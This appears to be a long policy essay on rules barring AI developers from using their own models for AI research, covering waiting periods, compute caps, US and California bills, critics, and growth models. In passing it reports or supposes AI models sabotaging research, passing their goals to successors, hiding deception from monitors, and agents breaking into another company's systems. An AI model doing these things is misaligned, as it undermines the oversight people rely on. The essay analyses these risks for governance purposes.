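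The end of training can be hard to date, because developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, and often train a finished model further. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed starting the wait when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. Since any change to the weights produces a different hash, the developer could not test one model and secretly use another.

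The developer could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. annawang chose not to block this because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because improvements in method would pile up and could later cause a sudden jump. In an emergency, such as when a model was already doing damage and had to be stopped, the auditor could let the developer use a named checkpoint early.

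California may soon have to settle such details in law. SB 27, a bill introduced there in December 2026, would measure the wait from the last change to a model's weights, so further training would restart it. The bill does not yet set the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors.

#### Which models have to wait

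Amodei's wording covers a frontier model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so the rule needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose a significant gain means ten points on some index, and a company trains a series of models that each gain four. If the regulator compares each model with the one before it, no model ever has to wait. annawang's proposal avoids this by comparing a new model with the last one that completed its wait. The third model in the series, twelve points above that baseline, would then trigger a new waiting period. A minimum capability level would exempt the many models too weak to matter.

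The nine-month limit needs no such comparison, because it would cover every model, whether or not it was better than the last. SB 27 covers models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Size is easier to measure than capability, but this threshold leaves a loophole. Lifland and colleagues point out that training methods improve so fast that a new model just under the threshold may already be better than the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. The company could then do its research with the smaller model without waiting.

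Another loophole is similar to two companies trading models under a full bar. SB 27 would let a developer serve a new model to customers during the wait, and a startup among those customers could use it for AI research. If the results then reached the developer, the wait would have achieved little.

#### What the delay might prevent

At present, a model capable of sabotaging research or passing its own goals to its successor can have the opportunity as soon as its developer starts using it for research. Under the nine-month limit, developers would use older and presumably weaker models instead, which the AI Futures Project considers a main benefit.

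People would also have nine months to study the new model before the developer could use it to work on its successor. If the public had access to the model, ordinary users might find faults that the developer's tests had missed. The group would ideally exempt monitoring from the rule. A newer model could then monitor an older one and might detect deception that people would miss. This assumes that the newer model is trustworthy, though, and people would have studied that model the least.

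But a delay does not change a model's goals. If nobody finds the problem in time, the same model starts work on its successor nine months later, and the wait has only postponed the sabotage. annawang suggests the wait may need to grow as models improve, because some faults are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, when a task runs for a long time or when a model carries memories between tasks.

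Anthropic's 14-day trial is short by that standard. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The comparison is rough because a developer can begin some tests before training ends. Still, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time for a full evaluation and some response to the findings.

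#### The criticism of Amodei's offer

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 more days. He says even that is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits, whereas researchers would carry on with the previous model.

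Häggström knows that Amodei also wants the longer legal wait, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt it unless its competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. In an earlier post, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow it to 50 km/h. After reading the new essay, he thinks 85 is more accurate.

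Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great and that people can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With leads that short, waiting 90 days while competitors carried on would be a large sacrifice. That explains why he wants a law to require the longer wait, but it does not show that 14 days is long enough for the tests.

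Lifland views the trial more favorably, although his group wants a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible. He calls the 14 days non-negligible and values the practice Anthropic would get in slowing down this way. He also welcomes the 60-to-90-day proposal but wants a longer period, because his group projects that 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attacks the premise behind the whole package, which is Amodei's belief that companies can make the risks of AI very small if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers even the best practice that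 Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

If he is right, a waiting period is much less useful than it appears. A ninety-day wait helps when testers know how to look for a dangerous flaw and need time to do it, but much less when no existing test could reveal the flaw. In that case, the agency's power to extend the wait would matter more than its initial length.

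### The rules compared with the full bar

Any of these rules would require someone to check compliance. Amodei would rely partly on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a delay on internal deployment also requires verified records of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise run the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A company could evade a full bar or a release-first rule in the same way, and could evade internal model transparency by running an undeclared model on those chips.

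| Rule | Whom it binds | When a developer may use its own model for AI R&D | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bar (cross-use version) | Every developer | Never | Who made each model in use, and whether its work counts as AI R&D |
| Internal model transparency | Developers on a list that somebody must still draw up | At once, if it serves the model to rivals | Whether rivals get the same model at full strength and an affordable price, and whether the developer is using others in secret |
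| Release first | AI developers generally | From the day of public release | Whether the model doing the research is the one the public has |
| Release first, then 90 days | The whole AI industry | After 90 days of public deployment | The release date, and how far the public version differs from the internal one |
| Nine-month age limit | American AI companies, at first | Nine months after training ends | When training ended, and whether any newer model is assisting AI R&D |
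| Legal waiting period | Frontier developers | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides so | Whether the model is significantly more capable, when its clock started and what it does during the wait |
| Anthropic's trial | Anthropic, voluntarily | 14 days after training ends | Whether the model advances the frontier, and what it does during the 14 days |

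## The case against the rule: harmful, unnecessary or too weak

Supporters of the full bar and of the milder rules agree that a developer gains too much from having its best model to itself. Some opponents want a careful developer to have that advantage. Others want everyone to have the model and nobody to slow down, and still others doubt that AI will improve itself in a way that calls for a law. Some people fear self-improvement as much as the rule's supporters do, but think that changing whose model a company uses would hardly help.

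### A careful developer needs a lead

Andreas Kirsch, a machine learning researcher, took issue with Howard's proposal on the ground that a better-governed developer should keep a comfortable lead.

A lead gives a company time to investigate if it finds something alarming in a new model. If its closest rival is nine months behind, it can spend half a year on the problem and still be first, but with a two-week lead it would lose first place by taking even a month. A company that stays ahead also gets to decide how to train and guard the first really dangerous system. Howard's leader-only version of the rule would shrink the lead, because the rival could use the leader's best model for research and the leader couldn't. This argument holds as long as the leader is better than the company that would overtake it, even if it isn't especially good.

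An August 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives five criteria for near-term policy, one of which is to avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries". The leader-only version fails this test whenever the most cautious company also has the best model. The cross-use version applies the same rule to every company, but the one with the best model loses most when they all have to use another company's. Both versions also favour cheats if inspectors can't see what happens inside a company, since a careful company obeys while a careless one secretly keeps using its own model.

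But someone would have to decide which company is better governed, and every company has a reason to name itself. Recent incidents don't settle the question. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar incidents, though IFP describes them as less involved. IFP also says a large lead could itself be dangerous. A company whose internal models were far ahead of the public ones could gain great economic power, or an edge in cyber operations and persuasion. IFP calls this speculative but notes that companies have often used such imbalances to do widespread harm. A company's good behaviour in a close race is also weak evidence of how it would behave with a nine-month lead.

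Also, no company has a comfortable lead yet, and the most obvious way to get one is to privately use its best model to build a better one, several times over, which is what the rule's supporters fear. The careful company would have to take that risk first to have time to be careful later. Kirsch's side could answer that a careless company will take the same risk anyway. That may be true, but it is a reason to bind every company. A waiting period for all developers would harm a careful leader much less than Howard's rule would, because each company would lose about the same amount of time and their order wouldn't change much.

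### Open tools and no slowdown

Howard himself opposes slowing RSI and wants to open it up. People who agree with him think the danger is that a handful of companies have a research tool nobody else has. They would share the tool, and they think a rule that also slows research would waste part of the tool's value. Even IFP, which wants the government to prepare for a possible slowdown, says that slowing frontier AI development could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures for diseases.

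Openness could also benefit science. In 2020 OpenAI published detailed information on the design, training and data of its model GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed measurements of how a model's abilities grow with computing power and data. Companies now keep much of the crucial information about automated research to themselves, and IFP would like the industry to return to publishing such details. Outsiders with tools as good as the companies' could test some of the companies' claims instead of taking them on trust.

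From this point of view, the cross-use version is worse than Howard's. It doesn't require anyone to share anything, and if a university group trained a model and published the weights, anyone else in the world, including OpenAI, could use it for AI research, but the group couldn't. A drafter could exempt published models, but that would make the rule close to Brinton's, which lets a developer use any model it has released. Brinton's rule gives supporters of open access the least to complain about, since a company could keep up its pace by publishing its models sooner.

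However, access to a model doesn't give everyone the same power, because research also takes chips. If a professor with a few dozen chips and a company with a hundred thousand get the same model, both will work faster, but the company can still run thousands of times as many experiments. Sharing would narrow the gaps between large companies much more than the gap between those companies and everyone else.

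It would also help attackers. IFP cites research in which models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. In areas like this, developing a countermeasure may take longer than exploiting a new capability, and faster research leaves defenders less time. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, but people who download a model can train the refusals away. Whether Howard is right therefore depends on whether a few companies with too much power are more dangerous than many people who get powerful tools before defences are ready. He can reasonably say that the companies' power is already a problem, but his opponents can reply that nobody can take back a published model.

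### Doubts about self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that recent progress in programming puts today's models on that path.

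Much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Code often qualifies because a program can run tests on it, but no program can check whether a research question deserves a month of work. Salvaggio accepts that the gains in coding are real but argues that they don't show progress in the other abilities a model would need to improve itself. Salvaggio sees the same limitation in METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, because it rests on tests with checkable answers.

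Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to go stale, because a thousand agents running on one model have all had the same training and tend to converge on similar tasks unless something new comes in from outside. The evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents had to design an experiment to answer each question, run it and evaluate the results without seeing the paper. Human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They didn't take feedback, and they carried on with approaches that had obviously failed.

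Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are less dismissive in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They too see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Someone who accepts this would probably direct political effort to hospitals, courts and computer security before regulating the tools AI researchers use.

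These arguments are stronger against full RSI than against the self-improvement already under way. At Anthropic, people still choose most of the questions and drop the bad ideas, while the model speeds up the rest of the work. Gains could compound under that arrangement even if agents left alone would repeat themselves. The experiments also conflict. In Anthropic's safety experiment, agents did far better than two human researchers, but people had written the scoring rubric, and Salvaggio would expect agents to need a clear score. IFP cautiously concludes that full automation could speed up progress dramatically or merely keep the present trend going.

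If Salvaggio is right that loops go stale without variety, the cross-use version of the rule could improve research at a company it was meant to slow down. A company that had used only its own model would have to work with one trained differently, which would add variety. The effect is probably small, since a company that wants variety can already try to buy access to another developer's model.

#### What the rule would cost if the sceptics are right

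The reply that a rule would do little harm if self-improvement matters little should persuade sceptics who think models hardly help with AI research. It is less likely to persuade sceptics like Salvaggio, who thinks models help a good deal with code. To them, the rule would prevent an imaginary danger by taking away a tool that engineers use all day.

How much the rule would slow a company's research depends on what its engineers could use instead of its own model. Suppose coding makes up 40% of the research work, and the company's own model makes coding four times as fast while a rival's makes it three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the company's own model makes the research as a whole 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4), or about 1.43, times as fast as working by hand, and the rival's model makes it about 1.36 times as fast. Switching to the rival's model would therefore slow the research by less than 5%.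 If nobody will sell the company a model and its engineers have to code by hand, the research would slow by 30%.

This example has no feedback loop, so a sceptic should expect the rule to impose roughly this burden. The formula also leaves out other burdens, such as moving thousands of engineers to unfamiliar tools and letting a rival's servers process the company's code. An engineer who maintains software for both a product and a training system might have to switch tools several times a day. The reply to sceptics is therefore sound only if rivals sell good coding models. The nine-month age limit is easier to defend on this ground, because engineers would always have some version of their own company's tool.

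### AI-driven research would go on

Under the cross-use version, Anthropic could replace Claude with OpenAI's best model and go on automating its research. That version would do little for people who think automated research is itself the danger. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The statement, issued on 28 September, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier models and repeated a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. It doesn't specify a limit, but its reasoning applies regardless of which company's model is used.

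The AI Futures Project has a more detailed plan. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing and would try to slow China down as well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which a country can't get alone. Amodei says little about international coordination, which Lifland takes to mean that he thinks a domestic slowdown might be enough.

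In August the group was less sure about the timing. Its members agreed that aggressive slowing should start by roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting at once would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good.

A pause could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training frontier models. The AI Futures Project admits that a company could still generate training data in advance and use it when the pause ended, and that human researchers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that allows some training.

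#### Caps on research compute

For that purpose, it prefers a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable. Most research ideas need testing on chips, whether a person, Claude or a rival's model came up with them. Suppose a company uses half its computing power for this research. Under an anti-dogfooding rule, it could switch to another developer's model and still use all of that computing power. A cap of 5% would cut that to a tenth, whichever model it used.

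Caps are also harder to abuse than a system in which officials judge how risky each company is. A company could bribe the government to ignore forbidden use of its chips, but the group thinks outsiders would catch this more easily, because a company has either stayed within its limit or it hasn't, whereas bias in an official's opinion about risk is hard to prove.

A company might get around a cap by supplying computing power to a customer who uses it to produce training data and sends the data back. To prevent this, the group would make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The cross-use version of the rule could hardly adopt the same remedy, because under it developers are supposed to get help from other companies' models.

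The group also concedes that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are good enough to help with safety research. A regulator could reduce this serious weakness by tightening the cap as models improve.

California may try a version of this. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. The act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to RSI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from the same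 day that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

#### Bills in Congress

The closest thing in Congress to a ban on AI-built AI is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning to introduce in late September. Stan (2026) describes the bill in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, based on a summary Khanna gave CNBC. It would outlaw recursively self-improving models, as well as models that, without human direction, rewrite their main goals or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

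The ban's effect would depend largely on how the bill defines recursive self-improvement. Lawyers could argue about whether Claude improves itself when it helps people build the next Claude. If Claude helps OpenAI build the next GPT, no model has literally improved itself, though the industry may be advancing just as fast. A ban with a narrow definition might therefore permit the same exchange of models as the cross-use version.

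*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would instead ban superintelligence itself. Their summary of the bill doesn't mention recursive self-improvement. It would bar anyone from developing or deploying a system that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

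Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to modify their own functions. The ban might cover a model that retrains itself. It is less clear that it would cover an agent that writes code for its successor, because the successor is a different model. But while the pause lasted, developers couldn't build advanced models with their own tools or anyone else's.

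Other bills would gather information while letting companies go on using their own models. The office of Rep. George Whitesides describes one of them, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Whitesides introduced it in August with Pat Harrigan, a Republican. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could also ask companies how much of that work happens without human review. IFP describes two more bills with reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research.

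The best reason to consider a weaker rule is that the stronger bills are unlikely to pass. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees at leading AI companies support the Sanders and Casar bill, but that it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much less sweeping measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

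An anti-dogfooding rule would let companies keep training and selling models, so it might attract more votes than a pause. It would also give inspectors practice in telling AI research from other work. But it could do harm if legislators passed it and then considered the problem solved. Someone who wants a pause can reasonably support the rule alongside a compute cap, but has much less reason to accept it as a substitute.

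### Developers in other countries

An American law would bind only American developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop using their own models for research and Chinese companies didn't, each Chinese company could still go through several generations of self-improvement by itself. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". IFP, which is much more open to pacing than Trump is, also warns that enforcement only at home may put American companies at a disadvantage.

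The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at about four to eight months. If American companies stopped, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up. The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies slowed down, China would have less capable models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. These are one group's rough estimates, and they would be too optimistic if Chinese developers rely less on copying than the group assumes.

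A rule that slowed American companies without stopping them would use up the lead more gradually. Suppose the lead is six months and the rule halves the speed of American progress. China would catch up after a year if it kept its present speed, or later if it had less to copy. The United States could also drop the rule when China got close, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its own proposals. That would require officials to notice in time and companies to speed up again quickly.

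The group adds that racing ahead may not protect the lead, because American companies can't yet defend their models against theft by a government. China might get superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while working hard on security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. That depends on companies using the time to improve their security, which an anti-dogfooding rule doesn't require.

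The argument about copying is also weaker for an anti-dogfooding rule than for a pause or a compute cap. Howard's version would give everyone else access to the leader's best model. If "everyone" included Chinese developers, they could use the model in their research and distill it, while the company that made it could do neither. A drafter could limit access to American companies, but the model would still pass through more people and computers, which would make it easier to steal. The cross-use version doesn't require developers to share their models, but it encourages them to trade the ones most useful for AI research.

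Even if the estimates are right, a national slowdown would gain about a year at most, according to the AI Futures Project, while an international agreement could gain several years and perhaps decades. Casar mentioned that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply is a good reason to have a law, but it doesn't explain what the United States should do if China doesn't follow its example.

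An agreement would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification technology built into hardware for a future deal between the United States and China. IFP also recommends work on verification, and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead in the meantime.

A government could also evade an international anti-dogfooding rule if it could direct several of its companies. It could have each one use another's models to build its own. No company would be using its own models, but the country as a whole could still go through repeated generations of self-improvement. A cap on the computing power each country devotes to AI research would limit this, because it would count every company's research, whichever models they used.

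## How much would the rule slow AI progress?

If developers can exchange models, the cross-use version of the rule slows them only to the extent that the model they get is worse than their own or reaches them later. An example with two invented developers separates these two effects. It uses round numbers for illustration and doesn't estimate anything about real companies.

### An illustration with two developers

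Developer A's best model has 10 capability points and developer B's has 5. Each model improves by 1 + c/10 points a month, where c is the capability of the model its developer's researchers use as an accelerator. The researchers would gain the 1 point without AI, and the accelerator adds the rest. Improvement is continuous, and researchers always have the latest version of any model they are allowed to use.

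Without a rule, each developer uses its own model. Developer A starts out gaining 2 points a month and developer B 1.5. Their gains grow as their models improve, and after ten months A has about 44.4 points and B about 30.8.

Under the cross-use version of the rule, A's researchers use B's model and B's researchers use A's. A starts out gaining 1.5 points a month and B gains 2. After ten months A has about 38.5 points, which it would have reached in about 8.9 months without the rule, so the rule delays A, the leader, by a little over a month.

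The two developers together progress as fast under the rule as without it. Their monthly gains add up to 2 + (A + B)/10 points whether each uses its own model or the other's, so their combined capability rises from 15 points to about 75. The rule changes only the gap between them. When each uses its own model, the leader has the better one, and the gap grows at a rate of 10% a month, from 5 points to about 13.6. Under the rule, the developer that is behind uses the better model, and the gap shrinks at the same rate to about 1.8.

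B never quite catches up with A, so A can lose at most half of its original lead, plus the growth that half would have produced. In the long run, A's capability follows 17.5e^(t/10) instead of 20e^(t/10), where t is the time in months. This delays A by at most about 1.3 months (10 × ln(20/17.5)). If A and B had started with equal capability, each would have swapped its model for an equally good one, and there would be no delay.

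If each developer gets the other's model three months late, perhaps because the seller tests it before release, A has only about 28.9 points after ten months. (This assumes that both used their own latest models until the rule took effect.) A would have reached that score in about 6.7 months with its own model, and it falls further behind over time. Because the model each developer uses is always three months old, the long-run growth rate r satisfies r = 0.1 × e^(−3r), which gives about 7.9% a month, compared with 10% without the lag. A's growth would slow to the same 7.9% if it kept its own model but had to wait three months before using each new version.

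| What each developer uses | A after ten months | B after ten months | A's delay by then | Long-run growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own model, at once | 44.4 | 30.8 | None | 10% |
| The other's model, at once | 38.5 | 36.7 | 1.1 months | 10% |
| Its own model, three months late | 33.8 | 22.8 | 2.2 months | 7.9% |
| The other's model, three months late | 28.9 | 27.7 | 3.3 months | 7.9% |

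In this example, the lag in supply matters more than whose model a developer uses. A loses about a month in total by switching models, but it loses about six days of every month to the lag. A full bar with prompt supply would slow A less than a three-month wait that let it keep its own model.

This result depends heavily on the two developers being equally good at using a model. Suppose A has more chips and better staff, so that it progresses twice as fast as B when both use the same model. If each used its own model, A would grow at 20% a month in the long run and B at 10%. Under the cross-use version, both would grow at about 14%, the square root of 20% × 10%, because the developer that gets less out of a model would have the better one. A's slowdown would be permanent even if each developer supplied its new models to the other instantly.

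The slowdown would also be permanent if a developer got less help from a rival's model than from an equally capable model of its own, for instance because each developer trains its model on its own code. If each got only 80% as much help from the other's model, long-run growth would fall to 8% a month, nearly as large a drop as the three-month lag would cause.

The example also assumes that each extra point of capability adds the same amount of help. If each point helped more than the one before, keeping the best tool at the leading developer would produce more total progress, so the rule would slow progress more. If all models above a certain level helped about equally, the rule would slow it less. Finally, the example assumes strong feedback, with A's monthly gain rising from 2 points to more than 5 in ten months. If the feedback were weaker, A would lose fewer points over that period from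 a switch or a lag.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed evidence from a real company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models free of charge for the analysis.

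The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's system for combining benchmark results into a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time.

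Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends a lot on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump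 with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without AI help would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice that rate. A rule that removed all AI help would therefore slow it by about 40%. The cross-use version of the rule should slow Anthropic less, since the company could still use other developers' models.

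Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Once he counts the likely growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. In that case, losing all of AI's help would slow Anthropic by at most a quarter, leaving it at more than 1.5 times its old rate. But by Tadepalli's account, Anthropic had reason to add the computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. If a rule slowed them down again, Anthropic might move some of that computing power elsewhere, and the slowdown would be larger.

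Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for predicting a rule's effect. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it may not be able to complain freely.

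METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

#### The earlier speed-up

AI progress can double in speed without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Three of the four capability measures in its broader analysis had accelerated. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. The speedup on the index was about as large as the one METR reports, and it came when models wrote very little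 of Anthropic's code.

METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change, and the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. Yet Epoch AI describes the public frontier since September 2024 as a straight line rising 14 points a year, with no bend like the one METR finds at Anthropic in October 2025. Both may be right if the bend appears mainly in Anthropic's models, some of which are unreleased. METR's lower figure for all developers is some evidence for this. A line based mostly on older models could also miss a recent bend.

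#### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore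 guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a worse tool would slow progress. Suppose Claude makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast and a rival's model would make them five times as fast. Scarce chips limit how much a better model helps, so halving the researchers' speed would cut the rate at which methods improve only to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it was. Training compute would keep growing as before, so overall progress would slow by less than 29%.

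### How far behind the substitute would be

The loss also depends on how far the best permitted model trails the developer's own. METR's report plots Anthropic's internal models by the date when most employees could use them. Brinton compared these with the publicly available models for each day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points. Variants of the calculation give 4.5 and 5.4; the higher figure accounts for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable. The gap in research tools was larger if some researchers had a model before most of their colleagues.

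At 14 points a year, 5 points is a little over four months of progress. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, and because another Epoch AI figure implies faster progress. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At that rate, 5 points would take two and a half months.

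Brinton's 5-point figure best fits a release-first rule, which would limit Anthropic to models the public already has. The cross-use version would replace Claude with the best model that OpenAI, Google or another developer was willing to supply. The loss would be smaller than 5 points if a rival's public model were better than Anthropic's, and larger if rivals held back their best models. If no developer supplied a model, Anthropic would have to use open-weight models. These are 8 points behind closed models, most of which are already public, so adding that gap to Brinton's 5 points suggests the loss could be about 13 points.

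*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the speed-ups that AI engineers report to estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each extra point on Epoch AI's index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. At that rate, a tool 5 points weaker would leave research about 35% less productive, and one 13 points weaker would leave it about 67% less productive. The true losses are probably smaller, because self-reported speed-ups tend to be too high. Capability growth would also slow by less than research productivity falls, because growth in training compute raises capability too.

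These losses could grow if models improve faster because, as Patel points out, the same delay in months then means a larger gap in capability. If the index rises 14 points a year, a four-month-old model is about 4.7 points behind. At twice that pace, it is more than 9 points behind, so a rule that seemed mild when it passed would have become much stricter.

### Whether gains feed on themselves

In the two-developer example, the lag lowered growth permanently because each improvement helped to produce the next. Whether this happens in reality depends on how strong that feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength with elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%.

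The authors start from a standard model of innovation in which researchers improve algorithms, and the existing stock of algorithms makes further improvements easier or harder to find. They then add AI. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

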